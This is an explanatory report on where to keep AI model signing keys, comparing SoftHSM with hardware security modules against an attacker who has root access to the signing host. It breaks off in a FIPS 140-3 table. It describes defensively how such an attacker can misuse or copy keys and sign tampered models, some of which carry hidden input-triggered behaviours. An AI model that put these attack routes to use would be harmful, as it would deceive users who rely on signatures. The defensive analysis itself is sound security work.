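# SoftHSM and hardware security modules as protection for AI model signing keys on a compromised host

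## What do signing keys for AI models certify, and what does an attacker want from them?

A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate, tamper-resistant computer that stores cryptographic keys and performs operations with them internally. SoftHSM is a program that offers applications the same interface as an HSM but runs on an ordinary computer alongside other software. Software companies have long used HSMs to protect the keys they use to sign their programs. AI developers have more recently begun to sign their models, and they too must decide where to keep the key. This decision matters most when an attacker has taken over the machine that requests the signatures.

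### Why developers sign models

A trained AI model is a collection of files, made up mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A 2025 Google post on model signing describes three usual stages before a model is used: one team trains a large general model, a second tunes it for a particular task, and a third builds it into an application. The teams often belong to different companies and pass the files along through model hubs, which are public or internal repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on an open hub shows whether an uploaded model matches what its developer trained.

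Nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and users find out only when they run it, according to Mihai Maruseac in the podcast episode *Signing the Future* (2026). Maruseac works on security at OpenAI and leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry body behind the podcast. He said that several accounts on Hugging Face have offered "Llama" models. One was Meta's, and others belonged to security researchers who wanted to show that users can't rely on a model's name. He also described interns who sabotaged a colleague's training job by corrupting a saved checkpoint, from which the job then restarted.

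### From file to verification

One release, DashCamNet, is enough to show the four ideas behind signing. NVIDIA publishes the model in NGC, its catalogue of models and software, and uses it as the worked example in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file whose hash matches that of a given file. A user who knows the right hashes can therefore check all 131 gigabytes of the copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue against a few lines of text. On its own, however, a hash protects only against accidents, because an attacker who can replace the model on a website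 can usually replace the hash printed next to it.

A key pair closes that gap. It consists of two mathematically linked numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps one of them secret (the private key, or signing key) and publishes the other (the public key). Two operations go with them:

- Sign(private key, message) produces a signature, which is a short string of data.
- Verify(public key, message, signature) gives "accept" or "reject".

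Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes verification or work out the private key from the public one. A signature is also valid only for the message the key's owner signed, so verification fails if an attacker copies it onto another message.

A public key is a number that does not identify its owner. A certificate is a statement that the key belongs to a particular organisation, signed by a certificate authority such as DigiCert with its own key. A higher authority may certify that key in turn, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the verifier already has and trusts. If an attacker obtains a private key, its owner or the authority can revoke the matching certificate, telling verifiers to stop accepting it.

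NVIDIA trains, optimises and packages DashCamNet. Just before publication, a signing program computes the hash of every file, writes the hashes into a list, and signs the list with NVIDIA's private key. NVIDIA puts the signature file in the catalogue next to the model. A user then downloads the model, the signature file and NVIDIA's public certificate. The verification tool first checks the signature on the list against the certificate, then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares each result with the list. If everything matches, the tool prints "Verification succeeded."

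Two features of this procedure limit what the user learns from that message. Under NVIDIA's instructions, she fetches the certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the model, so on a first download she relies on that service for the right certificate. And the signature can reveal only changes made after signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing at both points. Google similarly says that users can trust the signed model provided that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

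### The OMS format

NVIDIA's signature file follows the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, which was presented in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025). The central part of the signature file is a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash. The manifest can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces the model can process). One signature covers the whole manifest. The signature is "detached", meaning that it is stored in a separate file and leaves the model's files unchanged.

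Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the library that implements the format, describes three layers in the signature file. The manifest forms a statement that follows in-toto, a standard format software developers already use for claims about programs. An "envelope" holds the statement and its signature. An outer bundle adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

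CoSAI gives practical reasons for this design. If a developer signed every file separately, users would have to collect and check many signatures, and the set could become inconsistent. A list of separate hashes also lets a computer hash many files in parallel and lets a user who needs only one version of the weights check that version alone. The library can hash extremely large files in portions.

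The signing key signs only a short statement about the model. The device that holds the key never receives the weights, so it cannot check them, and one signature is enough to make a model of any size pass as genuine.

OMS leaves the choice of key to the publisher. Maruseac and Wickens's specification allows certificates from a public or company authority, self-signed certificates (issued by the key's owner), and "bare" keys with no certificate. It also allows the library's default, Sigstore, a free signing service that replaces the long-lived key with a short-lived certificate tied to a login. In the library's example of a bare key, the developer generates the private key in an ordinary file on disk. Since version 1.1, the library can also use a key inside an HSM, a USB security key or a software token such as SoftHSM. It accesses these through PKCS#11, the standard programming interface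 for such devices. Maruseac described the support for traditional keys as a stopgap for organisations that have not adopted Sigstore or that want to keep an existing signing system.

### Who uses it

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, a month before the library reached version 1.0. IBM followed, and signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints that it puts on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. Under IBM's current instructions, in *Granite trust, safety and security*, users verify Granite 4.2 and earlier against an IBM login identity through Sigstore, and Granite 5.0 and later against a certificate chain that ends at a DigiCert root. IBM, one of the format's main adopters, has therefore moved from keyless signing to a conventional certificate, which needs a private key that somebody has to guard. Neither NVIDIA's nor IBM's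 instructions for users describe where the company keeps that key.

Adoption is thinner elsewhere. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists Cohere as an adopter alongside IBM. Kaggle worked with Google on signing models automatically at upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) still called this a prototype, but a year later Maruseac described Kaggle's upload library as generating signatures and Kaggle's servers as checking them. Red Hat distributes its own build of the model-signing library, which PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026) labels a "Tech Preview".

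The software is young. Version 1.1.1 came out on 10 October 2025, and in July 2026 Maruseac was still promising version 1.2 "soon". Google called version 1.0 the first stable release, but the package's listing classes 1.1.1 as alpha, and IBM tells users that model signing is "an experimental feature" that may change in incompatible ways. DepScope's *model-signing*, a page of automatically collected statistics, lists 1,584 downloads of the library a week. Every careful user of a signed model would need the tool, so this small number suggests that far more people download signed models than verify them, although one download can serve many checks. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually check signatures whenever they load a model, which would save users from doing it themselves, but in July 2026 this was still a plan.

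Many users may therefore accept an attacker's unsigned fake. The signing key becomes worth attacking where somebody checks signatures, for instance in a company whose systems refuse to load any model without a valid one. The signature may be the only thing such a company checks.

### Three kinds of signed claim

A signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. CoSAI bases its advice on this distinction. In what it calls the claimant model, the producer signs its claims and each consumer decides whose claims to believe. If a claim turns out to be false, the consumer can trust that producer less in future. This fails once somebody else can sign in the producer's name, because consumers then believe or blame the wrong party.

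CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity (it has this hash), provenance (this process produced it from these inputs) and properties (such as its score on a test). For a developer who releases models, three statements matter most, and an attacker would forge each for a different purpose.

A signature on model weights certifies that the files are the ones the developer meant to publish. An attacker who can forge it can pass off altered files as the developer's own. Google lists several possible alterations: slight changes to the weights, hidden behaviours that appear only on specific inputs, and ordinary malicious code, which some file formats can carry and which runs when a user loads the model. The victim is unlikely to notice, because she cannot interpret the weights and the signature check, the only one available to her, has passed.

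In a signed evaluation result, a developer or outside tester states that a given model reached a given score or passed a given safety test. CoSAI expects organisations to write such scores into their deployment policies, for example by admitting only models above some threshold. An attacker who forges a result can get a weak or dangerous model past that rule without changing the model. The attacker could also forge a bad result to keep a competitor's sound model out.

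A **release approval** certifies that the people responsible have authorised a particular version for publication or use. A forged approval can do harm even if the weights and scores are genuine, because the developer may have held the model back for good reason. An attacker could use one to push an unfinished model, or one that failed review, into a system that deploys any model with the right signature.

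Only the first of these has a settled format. OMS signs file hashes, and each signature file holds a single kind of statement. Maruseac said in July 2026 that version 2 should gather evaluation scores and other claims into one file, because a long development process would otherwise leave a model with tens of signature files. One proposal was a file with one signed claim per line. He noted that somebody could delete a line. An attacker could then hide a bad evaluation without a key.

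Until such a format exists, the categories are hard to separate in practice. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so anyone who sees a valid NVIDIA signature will reasonably assume that NVIDIA also approved the release. The key then certifies more than the statement contains, and a single forged signature on the weights also makes the release look approved.

### How an application uses a key through PKCS#11

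SoftHSM and most HSMs share the PKCS#11 interface. In PKCS#11, a "token" is a device that stores objects, including keys, and performs operations with them. An application loads a library supplied for the token and uses it to have the token do the cryptography.

The *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025), published by OASIS, which maintains the standard, sets out who may request a signature. A security officer initialises the token and sets a PIN for the normal user. Only the normal user can access private objects, and only after logging in, usually with that PIN. The application then looks up the key by its label or identifier and receives a handle, a number that refers to the key in later requests. To get a signature, it passes the handle and the data to the token, which returns the signature. The application does not need the value of the private key at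 any point in this exchange.

The OMS library works this way. The developer gives it a short address that identifies the token and the key, instead of the name of a key file. The address can include the PIN, or the library can read the PIN from a file. Either option is convenient for automatic signing, where no one is present to type the PIN, but it also puts the PIN on the host, the general-purpose computer whose programs request signatures.

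Each key on a token has attributes, which are settings that govern what the token may do with the key. Four of them concern secrecy. Cryptsoft's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, an online copy of the specification, gives the rules, and *PKCS #11 Attributes*, from the HSM maker Thales, explains the difference between the first two plainly.

| Attribute | Meaning when true | Permitted change |
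|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | The token does not give out the private value in readable form | From false to true only |
| Extractable | The token may export the key in encrypted form, "wrapped" under another key | From true to false only |
| Always sensitive | "Sensitive" has been true for the key's whole life | None by the application |
| Never extractable | "Extractable" has been false for the key's whole life | None by the application |

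An owner can tighten the first two rules but cannot loosen them again. Setting "extractable" to false also blocks release in readable form, so a non-extractable key should not come out through the interface at all. The last two attributes record the key's history, which matters because a key that was extractable for its first hour may have a copy somewhere, and switching the attribute off afterwards does not destroy that copy. For this reason, an application may not supply these history attributes when it generates or imports a key, as Cryptsoft specifies in the standard's notes on attributes.

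None of these four settings limits signing. A separate attribute marks a key as usable for signing, and it must be true for any signing key. So even a signing key with the strictest secrecy settings will sign whatever a logged-in application submits.

The settings also describe how an interface behaves, and a token's maker can implement that interface in hardware or software. OASIS notes that PKCS#11 makes every device look alike to the application, and that the "device" may be only a program running on a server. A key in SoftHSM and a key in a certified HSM can therefore have the same four values, so the application cannot tell from them whether the key is stored in dedicated hardware or in a file on the local disk.

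### What a compromised host changes

In this report, a compromised host is one where an attacker has root access, which is full control of the operating system, including the memory and files of every program. The attacker can read any file, replace any program, and act as any user, including the one that normally signs models.

The PIN gives little protection once an attacker has root access to the host. It helps against someone who steals a USB token, or against another user of the computer who lacks special rights. But an attacker with root access can read the file where an automated system stores its PIN. If a person types the PIN instead, the OASIS guide warns that a substituted library can intercept it. In either case, the token receives the correct PIN from the expected machine and accepts it.

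CoSAI argues that signing makes coordinated attacks much harder, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden must compromise several parties, for example both the infrastructure that produces the model and the infrastructure that signs claims about it. This holds when the two are separate. In many simple set-ups, one host assembles the release, computes the hashes and holds the login to the token, so an attacker with root access to that host can compromise both.

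An attacker in this position wants a signature that verifiers will accept on a statement the developer never made. The attacker can get it in two ways.

The first is extraction, which means copying the private key to use it elsewhere. The attacker can then sign any number of statements on his own computer without further access to the host, even months later, and the developer's machines will log none of it. Reinstalling the host or changing the PIN does not affect the copy. The only remedy is revocation, which works only for verifiers who learn of it and act on it.

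The second is misuse, which means getting fraudulent signatures from the key without copying it. The attacker has the compromised host send requests to the token as the legitimate signing program would, and the token signs them. The attacker can get new signatures only until the developer cleans the host or unplugs the token. If the token or a server in front of it keeps a log that the host cannot alter, the developer may also be able to find out how many signatures the attacker obtained.

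Signatures the attacker has already obtained remain valid because they were made with the real key, and no mathematical test can distinguish them from legitimate ones. The developer must either identify each fraudulent signature and warn users, or revoke the certificate and re-sign every genuine model with a new key.

How much worse key extraction is than misuse depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to sign false statements for years, or sell the ability to do so, needs the key itself. One who wants to plant a single altered model needs only one signature over one manifest, and a few moments of misuse are enough to get it. Making a key non-extractable is meant to stop the first attacker but does nothing to stop the second, whether the key is in SoftHSM or the most expensive hardware available.

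## How does SoftHSM store a key, and what can an attacker who controls the machine reach?

The OpenDNSSEC project wrote SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM, so that its users would not have to buy hardware. The project's main software signs records in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names and addresses, so that a computer looking up a website can check that the answer is genuine. That software handles its signing keys through PKCS#11, which meant that users needed an HSM or a smart card. According to OpenDNSSEC's *SoftHSM*, the developers worried that the cost would put people off.

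The first version of SoftHSM, which the project no longer supports, kept its keys in an SQLite database file. Version 2, a complete rewrite, encrypts sensitive data on disk and handles keys in memory more carefully.

### How version 2 stores and uses a key

SoftHSM stores each token as a set of files in a directory that the owner chooses in a configuration file. The security officer can reset a token, which destroys everything on it.

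SoftHSM uses the user PIN for encryption as well as for logging the application in. A developer who had looked at the source code concluded, on the bug tracker of ISC (the organisation behind the DNS server BIND), that SoftHSM encrypts all values marked as private under a key derived from the PIN. Someone who reads the files without the PIN sees those values only in encrypted form.

SoftHSM has no process of its own and does not listen on the network. It is a shared library, a body of code that an application loads and runs as part of itself, as an unsigned guide, Mintlify's *What is SoftHSM?*, describes. A developer who signs a model with it therefore sets off the following steps:

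1. The signing program loads the SoftHSM library, which reads the configuration file and finds the token.
2. The program passes the user PIN to the library, which can now decrypt the private objects.
3. The program asks for a signature on its short statement about the model. The library places the decrypted signing key in memory, and a general-purpose cryptographic library, either OpenSSL or Botan, computes the signature.
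4. The library returns the signature to the program.

All four steps happen inside one program on the host. During the third, the signing key is in the host's memory in readable form. Operating systems sometimes move unused memory to a "swap" area on disk, where a key could remain long after the program has ended. SoftHSM prevents this by requesting locked memory, which the system is not allowed to swap out. Mintlify notes that some container environments cannot lock memory, so people who build SoftHSM for them may have to turn this protection off. Automated release systems often run in containers, so a developer should check that the protection is on before relying on it.

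### What the design stops

The encryption protects a key on a stolen disk or stray backup only if the thief does not also have the PIN. If the host keeps the PIN in a file so that it can sign automatically, a copy of the whole disk contains both the encrypted key and the PIN needed to decrypt it. The PIN also needs to be long and random, rather than the four digits its name suggests, because a thief with a copy of the files can make unlimited guesses.

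File permissions keep out other users of the same computer without special rights. Mintlify recommends letting only the account that runs the signing service open the token directory. SoftHSM 2.7.0 added a setting for the permissions of new token files, and the sample configuration gives only their owner access. The setting does not change existing files, so an owner who upgrades has to check their permissions manually.

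SoftHSM also enforces the PKCS#11 rules on exporting keys. According to the release notes for OpenDNSSEC's *SoftHSM 2.3.0*, the library does not even hash a non-extractable key, except with the SHA family of hash functions, which the developers decided to allow. These checks prevent accidents, such as a badly written script leaving a signing key in a log file.

### What root access reaches

Each of these protections depends on the operating system, which an attacker with root access controls. He can obtain the PIN for either SoftHSM or a hardware token, but with SoftHSM he can also use it to decrypt the key.

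The attacker can also reach the decrypted key in memory. Locking memory keeps it out of the swap area but does not hide it from the operating system. OpenDNSSEC says that SoftHSM version 2 holds keys in readable form for as short a time as possible, but acknowledges that somebody with access to the memory could still try to intercept them. Brief exposure helps against a memory snapshot taken at a random moment, but much less against an attacker who stays on the host for weeks while it signs successive releases.

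The rule against export doesn't protect the key from an attacker with root access either. The library enforces the rule by checking a setting in the token's files. Both the library's code and those files are on the host, so the attacker can change them.

The "non-extractable" rule does not cover the files in which SoftHSM stores its keys. OpenDNSSEC's *SoftHSM v2* says that owners can back up their tokens with a regular file copy. Anyone who can read the token directory can therefore copy a "non-extractable" key in encrypted form, and only the PIN protects that copy.

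An attacker may not need root access. SoftHSM runs inside the program that calls it, so any other code in that program shares its memory, which OpenDNSSEC lists as a drawback. A program that signs models contains the OMS library and every package that library depends on. A single malicious package could have the same access to the signing key as SoftHSM.

An attacker who can make SoftHSM sign on a compromised host can usually also copy the key. A developer who finds an intruder on a host that signs with SoftHSM should therefore assume that the intruder has copied the key and revoke it, even if the logs show only one suspicious signature.

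OpenDNSSEC, the project behind SoftHSM, acknowledges that an encrypted key on disk is more vulnerable than one locked inside a device. Cloudflare's *SoftHSMv2*, a set of instructions for the company's customers, tells them to consider SoftHSM no more secure than private keys stored directly on disk. That is about right against an attacker with root access, but slightly overstated as a general rule, because the encryption does help when a thief has the disk but not the PIN.

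Developers on ISC's bug tracker disagreed about whether this left SoftHSM any purpose in live systems. One wrote that customers who want real security should buy a real HSM, and that SoftHSM was good enough for those who do not care. Another asked why people who do not care would not use OpenSSL and keep the private key on a USB stick in a safe. He thought this would be cheaper and more secure than an HSM where only a rarely used master key needs serious protection. His suggestion is worth considering for anyone who signs a few model releases a year, but it would not work for a company that signs every checkpoint automatically. Attackers on the network cannot reach a key in a safe until somebody plugs it in, when it becomes as exposed as a key in SoftHSM.

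### Maintenance and newer software tokens

SoftHSM went almost six years without a new version after OpenDNSSEC published *SoftHSM 2.6.1* (2020) in April 2020. In August 2024, Johansson announced in *SoftHSM is leaving the mothership* (2024) that the software would separate from OpenDNSSEC, and asked companies that used it to get in touch and help. He and a colleague were still looking for resources to deal with open bug reports and to prepare SoftHSM for post-quantum cryptography (algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers).

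Fedora, a Linux distribution, was packaging a release candidate of SoftHSM 2.7.0 by 12 January 2026. The finished version was out by 27 January, when Wang (2026), in *softhsm*, submitted an upgrade to it for the Yocto Project, a toolkit for building Linux systems. Snap Updates still listed 2.7.0 in September 2026. According to Red Hat's *Update SoftHSM to 2.7.0 when released*, this version supports PKCS#11 version 3.2, which gives applications access to post-quantum algorithms.

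The package tracker for Debian, another widely used distribution, still lists SoftHSM 2.6.1 in the stable, testing and unstable branches, and notes that a newer version exists. A developer who installs SoftHSM from Debian gets code from 2020, apart from Debian's own changes.

Two younger projects offer software tokens written in Rust, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. Kryoptic uses OpenSSL for its cryptography and keeps keys in an SQLite database or in NSS DB, another key database format. Its owner can restrict which algorithms each token offers. It also has a build meant for FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Jelen, one of Kryoptic's developers, gave a practical reason to prefer it in the 2025 conference talk *Taking OpenSSL to PKCS11 world and vice versa*, reporting that SoftHSM crashed or froze when an application used it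 through OpenSSL while SoftHSM was itself using OpenSSL.

The other is Craton HSM. Victor Bobrovskiy (2026), whose company makes it, argues against C++, the language SoftHSM is written in, in a post on the project's site. A miscalculated length can make a C++ program write past the end of a buffer, where a private key may be stored. A program can also use memory after releasing it and read fragments of a key that was there before. And C++ does not erase memory when a program has finished with it. In Craton HSM, the Rust compiler checks for the first two kinds of error in nearly all the code, and the types that hold keys erase their contents automatically.

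These are sound arguments about the language, but Bobrovskiy does not show that SoftHSM contains any of these faults, and he has a competing product to promote. His claim that SoftHSM had not had a release since 2020 was out of date when he published it in March 2026. Craton HSM was then at version 0.9.1, and an outside security audit was still only planned.

Safer memory handling helps against an attacker who can send requests to a token but does not control the host, because a programming error might otherwise expose the key. It does not help against an attacker with root access, who can get the key without such an error. Kryoptic is still a library that runs inside the calling program. Craton HSM can also run as a separate service that applications contact over an encrypted connection, which keeps a malicious package in the signing program away from the key's memory. An attacker with root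 access to the same host can still read the service's memory. Moving the service to another machine puts the key out of his direct reach, but the owner then has a second general-purpose computer to defend. Bobrovskiy calls Craton HSM a software token for the same uses as SoftHSM and says that it is not meant to replace hardware.

### Two stolen keys

Two thefts show what happens when software can reach an important key. Neither involved SoftHSM, so far as the companies have disclosed.

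In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, describes the group as affiliated with China. The hackers got in by forging access tokens, the signed statements that Microsoft's login service issues to confirm a user's identity. These are unrelated to PKCS#11 tokens. According to the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the signatures were valid because the group had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's email service also accepted that key for business and government mailboxes.

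The group made its tokens outside Microsoft's login service, and the company found no sign of an intrusion into that service. The US State Department was the first to notice the attack, in mid-June, using a mailbox log that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers with a premium service. The key was by then more than two years past its planned retirement date of March 2021.

Nobody outside the group knows how it got the key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, published in September 2023, said that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the automatic snapshot of the crashed program (a "crash dump") had contained the key. It said staff had then moved the snapshot to the corporate network, where the hackers could have taken it through an engineer's compromised account. In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction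 saying it had not found any crash dump with the key in it. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure signing environment through "operational errors". The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Microsoft had pursued 46 hypotheses and did not know how or when the key was stolen, partly because it no longer had the logs that might have shown this.

Even if the crash-dump theory is wrong, Microsoft's engineers considered it a credible way for the key to leak. The theory requires the signing key to have been in the memory of a running program, which is also where SoftHSM puts keys. The first step requires no attacker, because readable keys in ordinary memory can end up in snapshots and debugging files by accident. The people who handle those files may not know they contain a key.

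The Board found that Microsoft had not protected the key well enough. It advised cloud companies to keep keys in isolated systems, using dedicated HSMs where feasible, though it accepted that traditional HSMs may not cope with the largest services. Microsoft announced in September 2024 that it had moved its token-signing keys into HSMs. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) records that the company later moved the consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor shields from the rest of the computer. According to Microsoft, about 95 per cent of the virtual machines that sign for Entra ID, its business login service, had made the same move by November 2025. The company says that the changes help against the routes it suspects the hackers used. Nobody has established the actual route, so it is uncertain whether HSMs alone would have closed it.

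Microsoft could at least cut the thieves off quickly, because it ran the servers that checked the tokens. Soon after it invalidated the key in late June, the group went back to phishing for passwords. Keystone, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, was in a worse position in October 2026. *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an attacker who had broken into Keystone's website obtained the key its wallets use to prove they are genuine.

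A Keystone wallet uses the Keystone key to decrypt a code from the company's verification page, and the owner types the result back in. Although this is not a signing key, its theft has much the same consequence as the theft of one, because anyone with a copy can build a counterfeit wallet that passes the check. Keystone writes the key into write-once memory at the factory, so it cannot give existing devices a new one. It decided to destroy 18,835 unsold wallets.

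Keystone found the intrusion on 20 October and told customers that a wallet delivered before that date can be considered genuine if it passes the check. If a wallet with the old key arrived later, passing is not enough, and the owner should ask the company to confirm that it is genuine. The cut-off assumes that nobody had shipped a counterfeit earlier, but Keystone has not said when the attacker first got in. It had reported no counterfeits or thefts of cryptocurrency by 27 October.

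The Hacker News adds that Keystone has not disclosed where it stored the stolen key. But an intruder who got in through a monitoring tool on the company's website obtained it, so software must have been able to reach a copy. The write-once memory in every wallet did not protect that copy. A developer who generates a model-signing key in SoftHSM and later imports it into an HSM runs the same risk, because the original key files may survive on a disk or in a backup.

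### Where a software token belongs

SoftHSM is useful when the key is worth nothing to an attacker. Mintlify lists SoftHSM's main uses as development, testing, automated test pipelines and OpenDNSSEC. OpenDNSSEC also suggests it for people who want to try a system before buying an HSM.

A developer of AI models can likewise build a whole release process around SoftHSM and a throwaway key, including the steps that should fail, such as verifying an altered file. When she moves to hardware, she points the signing program at the HSM maker's library and generates a new key inside the device. The program should need little change. Verifiers must then stop trusting the test key, because otherwise anyone who has had access to a test machine can use that key to sign files they will accept.

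## How does a hardware security module keep a key from its host?

A hardware security module keeps its code, files and memory on a separate computer that accepts only a fixed set of requests. The host can request signatures, but no permitted request lets it read the module's memory. SoftHSM cannot protect a key from an attacker with root access because its code, files and memory are all on the host.

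### One signature, step by step

Suppose a developer replaces SoftHSM with an HSM and signs a model in the OMS format. The first step below happens once, and the rest happen at every release.

1. An administrator has the module generate a key pair and make the private key non-extractable. The module stores the private key and returns only the public key.
2. The signing program on the host logs in with the user PIN and gets a handle for the key, just as it would with SoftHSM.
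3. The program computes the hash of its short statement about the model and sends the hash and the handle to the module.
4. The module checks that the session has a valid login and that the key's attributes allow signing. It then computes the signature in its own memory.
5. The module returns the signature, and the program writes it into the signature file.

With ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, the fourth step takes two lines of arithmetic. The private key is a secret whole number *d*. The public key is *Q = dG*, a point on a curve, where the standard fixes the curve, the starting point *G* and a large number *n* for everyone. To sign a hash *h*, the module picks a fresh random number *k* and computes:

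- *r* = the x-coordinate of *kG* (mod *n*)
- *s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *k* (mod *n*)

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). A verifier computes (*h*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*, which equals *kG* if the signature is genuine, and checks that its x-coordinate matches *r*.

The private key *d* and the random number *k* used for each signature must both stay inside the module, because anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can work out *d*. The module therefore needs random numbers that nobody can predict, which are hard for an ordinary computer to produce. Smith (2010), in *Hardware Security Modules*, describes the usual solution, a generator that draws on a physical process such as electrical noise in a diode.

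The module receives only a hash, so it cannot check the model. An attacker with stolen login details can therefore use the HSM with no filtering of requests, as Aumasson and Majeri (2024) warn in *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets*.

### The computer inside the module

Smith helped develop the IBM 4758, an early HSM that sat inside a larger computer. He describes such a module as a small computer, often with an older and slower processor than a desktop machine, partly because a sealed case traps heat. It may have little memory and no disk. Aumasson and Majeri work at Taurus, a company that looks after cryptocurrency for banks, and drew on seven years of experience with three HSM models. They describe an HSM as containing a single chip that has a general processor and circuits for cryptography and runs a minimal version of Linux.

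An attacker with root access can replace the HSM maker's library on the host, just as he can replace SoftHSM. But this library only packages requests for the module and returns its answers, so changing it does not give him the key. He would need to change the firmware, the software that runs inside the module. HSM makers try to prevent this by signing their firmware, so that the module rejects any update without the maker's valid signature.

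Signed firmware shifts some of the trust to the manufacturer. Smith asks whether a module should erase its keys before it accepts an update. The owner would have to restore erased keys afterwards, but keeping them could let a rogue employee of the manufacturer steal them with a malicious update.

HSMs also have defences against people who can touch them. Smith says that specialists reject the marketing term "tamper-proof" and combine four more modest measures:

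- **Resistance** makes the case hard to open. The IBM 4758's resin snapped drill bits.
- **Evidence** leaves visible marks, such as a broken seal, but helps only if somebody inspects the device.
- **Detection** uses sensors. The IBM 4758 had a conductive mesh in its casing and monitored the mesh's electrical properties for signs of damage.
- **Response** erases the keys before an intruder reaches them. A false alarm can put the module out of action, sometimes permanently.

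These physical defences do little against an attacker with remote root access. Smith suggests that software on the host may well be a more serious threat than physical attack, which cannot be carried out over the internet. He argues that moving sensitive work to a dedicated machine may alone bring a significant gain. The module's separate memory provides most of the protection against a compromised host, while the resin and mesh protect against thieves and dishonest staff.

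An HSM can have bugs of its own. According to Aumasson and Majeri, HSMs may lack defenses that are standard on ordinary computers, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses to make memory errors harder to exploit. An attacker who finds an error in the code that handles requests may therefore be able to exploit it more easily than on a modern server. Researchers have found such errors in real devices.

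### Backups and clones

A key that exists in only one module is lost when that module fails. Aumasson and Majeri say a service that must stay available needs at least two HSMs, and they recommend backups that the owner has tested.

Owners can wrap an extractable key and export it, either to store it outside the device or to share it with other HSMs (Focardi and Luccio, 2021, *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*). Some makers also offer cloning, in which two of their modules identify each other and copy keys over an encrypted connection. Because cloning uses the maker's own mechanism, it can copy keys that the PKCS#11 interface would refuse to export.

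Smith points out that a company needs a way to move its keys when a manufacturer stops making its HSM or goes out of business, and that an attacker may be able to use the same method. The protection then depends on who can start a copy. An attacker with root access to the signing host can't get the backup login from it if that login never passes through the host. But if the signing program's login can be used to wrap keys, the attacker can wrap them too. Focardi and Luccio review two decades of research on flaws in the PKCS#11 functions that exposed keys.

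### What root access reaches in each kind of device

The same approach comes in several forms. A network HSM is an appliance that connects to hosts over a local network, while a plug-in card fits inside one host. A cloud key service lets customers send requests to hardware that the provider runs. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip built into a computer, and a USB token is a removable device with a similar chip.

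| Device | What root on the host can use | What should stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Network HSM | The host's login and every key it covers | The private keys, other customers' or teams' partitions, the administrator's login |
| Plug-in card | The host's login, the card's driver and any management tools on the host | The card's memory |
| Cloud key service | The host's cloud credentials and every operation they allow | The provider's hardware and its logs |
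| TPM | The chip, for as long as the attacker controls the host | Private keys that the chip does not allow anyone to export |
| USB token | The token, whenever someone has plugged it in and unlocked it | The private key, and all use of the token while it is unplugged |

The attacker can get signatures in every row, but the devices differ in how long and from where he can get them, and in what else his access includes.

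An attacker who copies the credentials for a network HSM or cloud service may be able to use them from another machine and so no longer need the host. Aumasson and Majeri advise owners to keep HSMs off the public internet and accept connections only from listed machines. With a card, TPM or USB token, the attacker has to keep sending requests through the host.

Management rights are a bigger concern in the cloud. The owner of an HSM in a locked room can reserve tasks such as copying keys for people who are physically present. Focardi and Luccio note that a cloud customer has to do everything through a remote interface. They propose separate logins for using and managing keys. The signing program can use a key, but only a key manager, whose login is kept off production machines, can manage the keys used for wrapping. They show that Amazon's AWS CloudHSM supports this division. If a developer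 gives her build server an administrator's cloud credentials, an attacker with root access to that server can do much more.

Aumasson and Majeri list several drawbacks of cloud HSMs: the provider's software may stand between the customer and the HSM, several customers may share one device, and customers have limited control over its settings. They also ask how a customer can be sure that the service uses a real HSM rather than an emulator.

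A USB token suits a developer who signs only a few releases a year. When it is unplugged between releases, it is as far out of a network attacker's reach as a key file on a USB stick in a safe. Unlike the stick, the token should not expose the key itself when it is plugged in.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers often judge HSMs by their certificates under the US government's FIPS 140-3 standard. Independent laboratories test each module, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner review the results, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. Of the standard's four levels, Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from a certification consultancy, summarises the first three and part of the fourth. The HSM maker Utimaco gives more detail on the fourth in *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*.

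| Level | Main requirements, each level adding to the one below |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least one approved algorithm and production-grade components |
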